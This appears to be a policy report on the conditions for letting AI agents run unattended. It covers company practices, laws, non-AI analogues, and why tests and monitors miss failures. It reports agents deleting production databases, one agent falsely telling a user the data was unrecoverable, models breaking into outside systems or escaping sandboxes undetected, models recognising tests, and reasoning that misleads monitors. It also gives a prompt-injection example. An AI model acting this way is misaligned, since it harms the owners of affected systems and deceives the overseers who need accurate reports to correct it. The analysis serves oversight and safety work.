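The "before" figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from a repeat of the first test. The agents also behaved better when they reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, proposing no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

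Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing rule. In Codex and Qwen Code, the stronger model let through at least as many forbidden actions as the weaker one. In Claude Code, the number let through fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on any request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked far more legitimate work with the stronger model.

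The extra sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so a business that doesn't know its own limits this precisely will see a smaller gain. The result still supports an easy-to-meet activation criterion: no agent starts an unattended run until someone has written down what it may change and whose property that is. A person can also approve the agent's plan before leaving it to run. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests they read plans more carefully.

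### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test, aimed at prompt injection. The operator asks whether, within one session, the agent can do each of these things:

- **A:** process input that the operator has no reason to trust, such as email from strangers
- **B:** access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** change something or communicate with the outside world.

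An agent may have any two of these properties. If it needs all three, it should not run without supervision, which Meta defines as human approval "or another reliable means of validation". This is because an attack needs all three. Suppose an agent manages someone's inbox, and a spam message contains hidden instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The agent reads the message (A), finds the private emails (B) and sends them (C).

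Removing any one of these properties blocks the attack. A business could let the agent read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment without real data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients.

The overnight refund agent described earlier has all three properties, since it reads customers' messages, sees their orders and pays out money. Under the rule, it should not run unattended unless something reliable checks its payments. The payment system's rules on recipients and amounts arguably provide that check, if they have passed the shop's tests. Because the agent can't write free-form emails, hidden instructions can't easily make it reveal another customer's data. A dishonest customer might still trick it into an undeserved refund, but the caps on amounts limit the loss, so the shop can defend running the agent unattended.

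Passing the test is not enough to justify activation because, as Meta acknowledges, it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change production systems but reads only trusted material. It passes with B and C, but could still delete a database by accident.

Evoke Security (2025), a security company, objects that asking for human approval shifts the burden to users, which fails in practice. The Claude Code study, in which testers caught few dangerous commands, supports this objection. An unattended agent also has no one to ask for approval. Meta itself expects the rule to fit background processes badly, so the operators of those processes have to remove a property or find an automated check they can trust.

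The three properties are also harder to identify than they seem. A trusted colleague can forward a hostile message, and an agent can save hidden instructions to a file in one session and read them in the next. The rule works best as a quick way for operators to reject a configuration before they test its reliability.

### Companies that leave coding agents alone

Coding agents at Stripe, a payments company, satisfy the rule because they can access almost nothing sensitive. According to Stripe's *Minions*, an employee typically describes a task in a chat message, and the agent works alone until it has a code change ready for review. In February 2026, Stripe was merging more than 1,300 of these changes a week. People wrote none of the code but reviewed every change.

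Stripe runs each agent on a disposable cloud machine in a test environment, without real customer data, production services or unrestricted internet access. It therefore gives the agent full permissions on that machine and lets it act without human confirmation. The agent gets a small selection of the nearly 500 available tools by default, and a separate control prevents it from using them destructively.

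Fixed scripts, rather than the model, carry out predictable steps such as checking the code's style and submitting it. The agent gets at most two rounds of Stripe's automated tests. If the code still fails, the work goes back to the employee, so the agent can't keep retrying indefinitely.

Stripe puts the main gate after the run, before code can affect customers. This is sound if reviewers read the code carefully. Stripe doesn't report how many changes they reject or how many defects they miss. At 1,300 changes a week, there are about 260 every working day. The account is good evidence that unattended coding is practical, but it doesn't show whether the review is strict enough.

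Other companies decide by type of action whether an agent may run unattended. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three of Anthropic's customers. An engineer at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and finished three code changes. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright instead of leaving them to the classifier. At Gusto, unattended jobs compile daily notes, but an engineer who works on production infrastructure checks each action by hand.

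An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The Nuro engineer checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before sending them. Anthropic published these accounts and presumably chose satisfied customers, so the accounts are better examples of careful practice than of typical practice.

### A named person at the production gate

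Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* (August 2026) gives businesses a fuller scheme for the software development lifecycle (SDLC). An agent may release software freely in the development environment. In production, it prepares the release, and a named release manager must authorise it. The rules for staging, where releases are tested before production, fall somewhere in between. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when customers remove human steps, so its decision to keep human authorisation in production deserves some weight.

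The playbook distinguishes instructions from controls. A written policy makes the agent likely to comply, while a hook is a small program that runs before each action and can block it regardless of the model's output. Companies can store the most important hooks where individual engineers can't switch them off. Anthropic's sample hook is fragile because it recognises a production release by words in the command. Anthropic's other precaution, giving agent jobs no production credentials by default, is stronger.

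Whenever someone changes the agent's instructions or hooks, a set of 20 to 50 real tasks runs automatically to check that the agent still works. The set gains a new test after each production incident. It can catch a change that badly damages the agent, but it can't establish that the agent is reliable. Even if the agent passes all 50 tasks, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 6% on its failure rate.

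The scheme makes one exception to the requirement for human authorisation. A conventional script monitors measures such as the rate of server errors. A reading one standard deviation from normal goes into a log. At two standard deviations, the agent may investigate without changing anything. At three, it may propose a fix or start a procedure that people approved beforehand, such as restoring the previous version. Staff must have practised that procedure regularly in staging. The exception makes sense because waiting for a person could prolong an outage, and people have already decided what the agent may do.

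### Three deletions

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database while he was using it to build software. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software, and had disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes first, according to SFist (2025). The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself, Fortune (2025) reported.

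The deletion was a safety matter. The false report was an operational failure, and if Lemkin had believed it, a temporary loss could have become permanent. The missing criterion was a technical barrier between development and production. Replit began separating the two databases automatically, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The freeze was only an instruction. Many businesses rely on such instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules in the instruction files that Claude Code reads with the tool's built-in controls. An automated count found a matching control for about 17% of the rules, and manual checks suggested the true share was well below that. Some rules, such as a ban on saving secrets in the code, depend on meaning, which a simple permission setting can't detect. An operator should list the rules that no control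 enforces and treat each as a request the agent may ignore.

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment of PocketOS, which makes software for running car rental businesses. The agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Even a person watching would have had little chance to intervene.

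Railway (2026), the company's cloud provider, explained that the agent had used a long-lived access token it found on a developer's machine. The token covered the whole account. Railway's website allowed users to undo a deletion within 48 hours, but the API the agent used deleted data immediately. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so they were deleted too (TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*). The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

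An operational error in staging thus became a safety failure because the agent could use access that nobody had given it for the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take. PocketOS needed credentials limited to staging, and backups that the same credential couldn't delete. The company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. For an operator, that is the right emphasis, because a business can remove a token but can't retrain the model. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its API, according to Tom's Hardware.

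Reports of the Replit and PocketOS cases mention no attacker. An agent that read only trusted material could have satisfied the Rule of Two and done the same damage.

**A Swedish television series, October 2026.** An agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a full season of a reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent was working unsupervised with access to the production server, and the backup failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Less is public about this case than about the other two. If the reports are right, the deletion was a safety failure, and the failed backup was an operational failure by the company, which had not met the criterion that recovery be tested. A trial restoration before activation would probably have exposed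 the backup problem.

### Agents that risk assessors refuse

These cases can't show how common formal gates are, and good survey evidence is lacking. The closest substitute is *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 people who develop agent products. Seven described limiting their agents' autonomy by having users confirm, approve or revise actions. Nine described controls on the data and tools agents could use. Others may have had such controls without mentioning them, and the sample is too small to estimate a rate for businesses in general.

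*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, found that risk assessors in some large organisations will not authorise an agent if they can't list its possible behaviours. Firms respond by narrowing the agent's task until the assessors can.

Reid and colleagues consulted people at insurers, financial companies, online marketplaces and startups. They found that firms generally use internal agents for work whose output people can review or software can verify, such as writing code. Agents that deal with outsiders have much narrower jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering customers' questions from a handbook. Even most of the startups they knew of supplied tightly limited agents. The evidence comes from a small selection of firms in mid-2026, so it suggests a tendency but may not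 represent the whole market.

Narrowing the task is a reasonable response, because a small task is easier to test and limits the harm from failures that the tests miss. But it removes much of the flexibility that makes an agent more useful than ordinary software. A gate that is too strict may also lead people to bypass it. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because constant permission requests were tempting its engineers to turn the checks off.

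Assessors could instead ask for a list of what an agent's credentials allow it to read, change, spend and send. An operator can usually produce that list, even though nobody can list everything a language model might try. The refund agent could misread a message in countless ways, but it can only look up orders and request refunds within fixed caps. For a coding agent that can run any command, the list has to cover everything its machine can reach. Stripe can keep that list short because it built the machine for the purpose, whereas a developer's laptop may hold forgotten tokens like the one at PocketOS.

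## Which activation conditions are set by law?

Few laws require an operator to show that an unattended AI system is ready before switching it on. California and New York require plans and reports for the most capable AI models, but no official has to approve an activation. The EU comes closer to requiring proof of readiness, though it is unclear whether its rules cover models that a developer uses only internally. Driverless cars, trading algorithms and medical tests face stricter requirements, which generally include evidence that the system both works and is safe.

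### Plans and reports in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

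That phrase covers decisions like Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, but the act doesn't define "extensively". A developer doesn't have to publish a report on a new model until it makes the model available to others. For internal use, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, so one could arrive long after the agents have started work.

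SB 53 requires only safety evidence, and only about catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. An agent that deletes one company's database falls far below this threshold, and the act sets no condition on how reliably an agent does its job.

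The act also leaves the criteria to the developer. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state requires a specific test, and IAPS notes that neither sets a minimum standard for the developer's plan. If a developer promises in its framework that no model will work unsupervised until it passes a stated test, California can fine the developer for breaking that promise. This makes a voluntary requirement enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. They can also change the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

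The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the law's revenue threshold. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, and the law gives no official the power to switch a model off.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in its amended form on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's duties, including those on internal use, but is stricter on some points. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and need the state's agreement to any reporting schedule other than every three months. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each.

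The RAISE Act sets one true precondition, which is that a large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it provides no operational or safety evidence. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), the version of the act passed in June 2025 would have banned the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended text has no such ban. Gluck's January 2026 comparison lists court orders among the attorney general's remedies, but the violations section of S. 8828 provides only for fines. New York's financial regulator can still write rules to implement the act. It could probably use them to demand more detailed reports,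 but it is less clear that it could add a test that a model must pass.

Both state laws may also face a federal challenge. DWT considers them prime targets of an order by President Trump that directs agencies to contest state AI laws. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to explain how they decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. Outside organisations licensed by the government would assess the largest developers.

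Obernolte and Franklin's bill treats catastrophic risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This compensatory test doesn't distinguish the people who benefit from those who bear the risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the proposal to 23 July. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

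### Does EU law cover a model used only internally?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. The code's signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Unlike the American state laws, this release gate makes going ahead depend on a finding. The code requires only safety evidence, and the developer makes the finding about its own model.

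The European Commission can check that finding. Since August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Restricting sales has little effect on a model that the company doesn't sell, so the Commission's power over such a model depends largely on whether the act covers internal use.

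In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) sets out the arguments on whether the act covers internal deployment and calls the question open. The case for coverage rests mainly on definitions. The act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". It also applies to a company that places a model on the market, and the Commission's guidelines give use in internal processes as an example. A developer whose European staff work with an unreleased agent could meet either description.

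The act has two main exceptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Recital 97 also excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

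Pistillo argues that these provisions are consistent. Internal deployment can fall under the act unless its only purpose is scientific research, while testing before internal deployment arguably falls outside it. On this reading, the act would cover an agent that writes code for a commercial product. Coverage is less clear for an agent that only runs experiments on new models, although its work may shape products the company later sells.

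This reading is plausible, but it leaves a gap during testing, when an operator most needs an activation condition. A model may do its first damage then, before anyone decides to use it. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase was written for deliberate trials and may not cover a test that reaches the real world by mistake.

On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents had left test environments and broken into other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the research exemption put such testing outside the act. The investigations would not themselves stop either company from running its agents, but they could establish whether the Commission has any authority over agents before release.

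| Rule | Evidence it demands | What the developer must do | Can an official stop internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety | Publish and follow a framework; report on internal use | No; fines only |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Safety | The same, and register | No; fines only |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety | Go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable | Not under the code itself |
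| EU AI Act | Safety | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Disputed for models used only internally |

### A waiting period for stronger models

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would apply directly to internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training.

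A waiting period alone doesn't require a developer to gather evidence, so 90 days could pass without the developer learning anything. The time would be useful if the developer spent it on supervised work, because three months would give testers a much better chance than Anthropic's one-day review did of seeing problems that appear only in long sessions. The wait should therefore last at least 60 or 90 days and end only when the developer has shown stated results.

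Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, for example by supporting rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The concern is fair for on-site evaluators and mandatory assessments, which cost a large company proportionately less. It is less persuasive against the wait, which would mainly delay whichever company had just built a much stronger model. Lawmakers could address the concern by having someone other than the leading developers define "much stronger".

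### California's permits for driverless cars

A driverless taxi company in California needs permission from two agencies before it activates a service. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides where and in what conditions the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. These decisions are separate from the company's own, such as Waymo's internal approval of each release.

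Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) shows how the two permissions work together. On 21 November 2025, the DMV allowed Waymo to operate in more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. To expand its paid service, Waymo then had to ask the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The letter would take effect only with the commission's written approval, and anyone had 20 days to object. For the previous expansion, the commission's approval came 45 days after the DMV's.

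The DMV permits driverless operation only under defined conditions. Waymo's permit covers freeways, all speed limits and all times of day, but excludes driving without a human when snow or ice is widespread. If a car encounters conditions outside its limits, it must be able to bring itself to a safe state. Defining the conditions makes violations easy to recognise, such as a driverless car operating in an unapproved city.

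The two agencies ask for both kinds of evidence. When Waymo received its first deployment permit in 2021, DMV rules required a manufacturer to summarise its testing and certify that it was satisfied the cars were safe. The passenger safety plan also covers operations, such as how staff help riders when a trip breaks down. The weakness is that the company certifies its own readiness and that neither document has to show a crash rate below a fixed limit.

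The permit makes up for some of this because the state can change it quickly. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, a day after the latest incident, without having to win a lawsuit first. Waymo could continue to serve city streets.

### Trading algorithms and Knight Capital

The EU has had detailed activation rules for trading algorithms since January 2018. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, an investment firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before using it or substantially updating it. A person designated by senior management must then authorise the launch. The firm must also set limits beforehand, such as on the number and value of orders, and have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders.

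These rules require both kinds of evidence. The algorithm must keep working when markets are under stress, which is an operational criterion, and must not contribute to disorderly trading, which protects everyone else in the market. The regulation still doesn't allow fully unattended operation. Staff don't approve each order, but they must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of a problem.

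The best-known argument for such rules is the 2012 trading failure at the American firm Knight Capital, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described in an order of October 2013. Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, incoming orders activated obsolete code on that server. The code did not register that the orders had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million.

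Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused the old code to run on those too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent 97 emails to staff that mentioned the error, but the company hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

The case strongly supports order limits, a kill function and a rehearsed rollback. It supports testing before launch less strongly, because a test in a separate environment might not have revealed that one live server lacked the new code. An automatic comparison of every live server with the approved configuration would have detected the missing code.

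The Knight case also shows the limits of legal duties. American rules already required firms like Knight to have controls that would prevent erroneous orders. Fourteen months after Knight's loss, the SEC enforced those rules with a $12 million fine, but the loss was nearly 40 times as large. The EU's rules are more specific, but they also rely mainly on the firm, since no regulator approves each algorithm before launch. Their main advantage is that an inspector can ask for the test results, the limits and the name of the person who authorised the launch.

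### A medical test with preset limits

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied a stricter condition to IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The company needed the FDA's authorisation before it could market the software for screening without a clinician also interpreting the images. The FDA granted authorisation in April 2018, and IDx-DR was the first device it allowed to be used this way.

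Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They set limits in advance for sensitivity, the share of people with the target disease whom the software detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears. They also measured how often the software could give a result.

| Measure | Preset limit | Result | What a failure means |
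|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | A patient with the disease goes home without a referral |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | A healthy patient sees a specialist unnecessarily |
| Usable result | None stated here | 96.1% | Staff must retake the pictures or refer the patient |

The trial therefore produced both operational and safety evidence. Keeping the measures separate matters because software could reach high sensitivity by rejecting every difficult image or by referring almost everyone. High specificity couldn't make up for missing too many patients with the disease.

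The sensitivity result was less certain than it looks in the table. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so it would count as inconclusive under AgentAssay's rule. The software also missed about one in eight people with the disease. Authorising it was still reasonable, because the FDA estimated that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. Without the software, those people would often not have been tested at all.

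The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease. The FDA also required a protocol for identifying software changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so a company can't get one version authorised and then freely sell a very different one.

### Utah's reviewed prescriptions

Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before an AI system could handle that class alone, according to Politico. The state and the company Doctronic announced the pilot in January 2026. It lets the system renew routine prescriptions for people who already take the drugs. The pilot excluded some riskier drugs, including painkillers with potential for abuse.

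This is a staged rollout written into an agreement with a regulator. The reviews can produce both kinds of evidence, since a doctor can see whether the system completed the renewal correctly and whether the drug could harm the patient. It also makes sense to count each drug class separately, because a good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of how the system will handle antidepressants.

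The number is modest, though. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would support an upper limit of about 1.2% on the serious error rate. That might be acceptable for delays or minor mistakes, but not for dangerous prescriptions, so the system also needs firm rules on which drugs and patients it may handle. Besides setting the number of reviews, the state has to decide how many errors would keep doctors reviewing renewals.

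### What makes a legal gate enforceable

The strictest of these conditions keep a system off by default. A company needs permission to sell a diagnostic device or run a driverless taxi service, so the system stays out of use if approval is delayed or evidence is missing. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can go ahead without permission, and the state has to discover a violation and prove it in court.

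A regulator also needs to be able to detect the activation. Anyone can notice a driverless car on a new road, but outsiders can't see a developer give thousands of agents access to its internal systems. A law on internal use would therefore need to make developers notify the regulator before that access begins, backed by on-site evaluators or protected whistleblowers. SB 53 already protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, which makes the law's other requirements easier to enforce.

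The criteria have to be specific enough for someone to fail them. This is easier for an eye test than for a general-purpose agent, which may do thousands of different jobs and has no single measure equivalent to sensitivity. Fixed numbers could also become outdated quickly. A law could do without a single accuracy target for all agents and instead require developers to list what each agent can access, test that they can stop it, and state before testing which results would keep it switched off. An inspector could check all of these without judging how capable the model is.

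Finally, somebody must be able to stop the system before the harm is done. The DMV could act within a day, which was fast enough for a recurring problem on freeways but would have been far too slow for Knight Capital. A legal power to suspend a system can prevent further incidents, but containing one in progress requires a stop control and preset limits. Because unattended agents can do serious damage in seconds, the law should require operators to have these controls working before activation and let the regulator suspend any operator that doesn't.

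## Why do gates miss failures, and when is permission withdrawn?

Gates miss failures mainly because tests are shorter and less varied than real work, and because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Operators should therefore grant permission for a limited time, and withdraw it when the agent crosses a preset limit or when the agent, its tools or its workload changes. In some of the most serious incidents of 2026, Claude models caused harm during tests, before anyone had decided to let them act on real systems.

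### Tests that are too short, too few or too alike

Anthropic reported in September that each run in the four incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. Claude Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan at its 67th action. An internal research model began approaching systems near its target at action 764, and Claude Opus 4.7 first found an outside company's system at action 1,816. A test that ended after 500 actions would have missed the last two of these events.

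Anthropic is extending its tests to thousands of turns. It has also restarted recorded runs just before the harmful step, which uses far fewer resources. But the model under test then continues from another model's actions, usually for only one turn, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do over a whole night.

Some behaviour is too rare for a test of ordinary work to catch. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, citing Anthropic's monitoring figures for Claude Mythos Preview, reports unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 1 in 500,000 completions. By the rule of three, a tester would need at least 1.5 million completions for a 95% chance of seeing one. Anthropic runs 50 million transcripts a week, so at a rate of 1 in 500,000 it could still see 100 such transfers weekly, even if each transcript held only one completion.

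A failure that is rare in ordinary work can be common in the situation that provokes it. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. At that rate, there would have been a 97% chance of seeing the problem in just two runs. Anthropic's earlier audits had missed it because none combined an impossible exercise with mixed evidence about whether the environment was real.

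The results also varied widely from one scenario to another.

| Simulated scenario | What Anthropic counted | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security exercise with no permitted solution | Severely harmful actions | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Coding task that the agent can't finish inside its sandbox | Attempts to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face | Attacks carried out | 0% | 0% | 0% |

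These audits used a model to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages probably overstate the risk in ordinary use. The differences between scenarios are more useful, because a tester who tried only the last scenario would have cleared Mythos 5, and one who tried only the second would have found nothing wrong with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's 24-hour review was similarly narrow, with only a small group of testers.

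An operator can't test every setting, but it can choose the ones most likely to cause trouble, such as broken tools, unclear limits, conflicting instructions and tasks with no permitted solution.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The signs appeared only in the model's internal activity, so a reader of the transcripts would not have seen them. Over a quarter of the evidence may therefore describe how the model acts when it suspects it is being graded, though the figure doesn't show that it behaved any better in those cases.

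Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A gate that relies on those tests could therefore admit a misaligned model. More specific tests can detect the difference. In the simulated attack on Hugging Face, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, while the production models never did.

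In the simulated security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved badly because they thought they were in a test, taking severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were fake. People usually worry that a model will behave well for that reason. The models were right about their surroundings, so the exercise can't show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a fake one. Anthropic suspects that models trained largely in simulations may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

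Mythos 5 made that mistake on the real internet. Anthropic later reran parts of its transcript with stronger evidence that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent to notice that a test has become real.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

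If tests miss a failure, monitoring may still catch it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, studies how well this works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitors often read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, because the reasoning may reveal a plan before the agent carries it out.

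AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, cites AISI figures showing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

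AISI also told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so monitors are still useful, but an operator shouldn't assume that a monitor that worked on an older model will work on a newer one.

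Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. By contrast, the monitor flagged the internal research model's incident, but probably would have missed it if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. An operator should therefore run one monitor with access to the reasoning and another with access only to the actions, and act on a warning from either.

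### Pressure on the people who decide

Thorough testing takes time, and Pistillo and colleagues describe pressure to cut human steps. That pressure grows with every step a company automates. Suppose a process has ten steps that each take a day, and automating a step cuts its time to almost nothing. Automating the first step shortens the process from ten days to nine, but automating the ninth shortens it from two days to one, which doubles the speed. If the last step is a safety review by people, it then takes up nearly all the remaining time and is the obvious source of delay.

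Anthropic has reported that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the tasks on which models practise, faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers had to judge every environment that the automated checks flagged, and Anthropic found that they had wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms. Some flawed environments therefore stayed in training longer than they should have.

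Anthropic also wanted to disclose the cybersecurity incidents quickly, so it investigated them with a faster search that missed the fourth one. It described the incidents in July as closer to operational failures, and later regretted that description because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Another example involves commercial pressure rather than a deadline. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training in respecting boundaries and one without. The version without it scored slightly worse on alignment, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic chose it and now considers leaving out the extra training a mistake. The choice was understandable on the evidence at the time, but when a safety difference is too small to measure reliably, it is better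 to measure it again before choosing based on usability.

None of this shows that a deadline led anyone to approve a model they thought unsafe. Companies also sometimes accept delays: Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI slowing some releases and pausing some training, though "neither is stopping." The evidence is still good enough to justify setting the criteria and the length of testing before choosing a launch date.

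### When the test was the activation

The misconfigured exercises connected Claude to the open internet, although nobody at Anthropic had decided to let it work there unattended. The same outside partner had built all of these exercises.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it, partly because the fictional target had the same name. It copied user data and deleted records. The research model entered an outside system and stopped once it realised the system was real. It probably stopped by luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

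The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which tried to abandon its task, found no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems. SecurityWeek reported that the session ended only when the model used up its computing budget. An unattended agent needs a permitted way to abandon its task, as well as an operator who can stop it.

Anthropic's change of mind about these incidents is relevant to whether operational failures and safety risks need separate clearance. The misconfiguration was an operational failure, and correcting it would have prevented all four break-ins. But the incidents also showed that the models would do harm to finish a task, and Anthropic found similar behaviour in simulated coding work. An operator who accepted the first explanation might have closed the internet connection and then given the same models access to live systems elsewhere.

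In a separate incident at AISI, the internet connection was deliberate. Internet access was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of the 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

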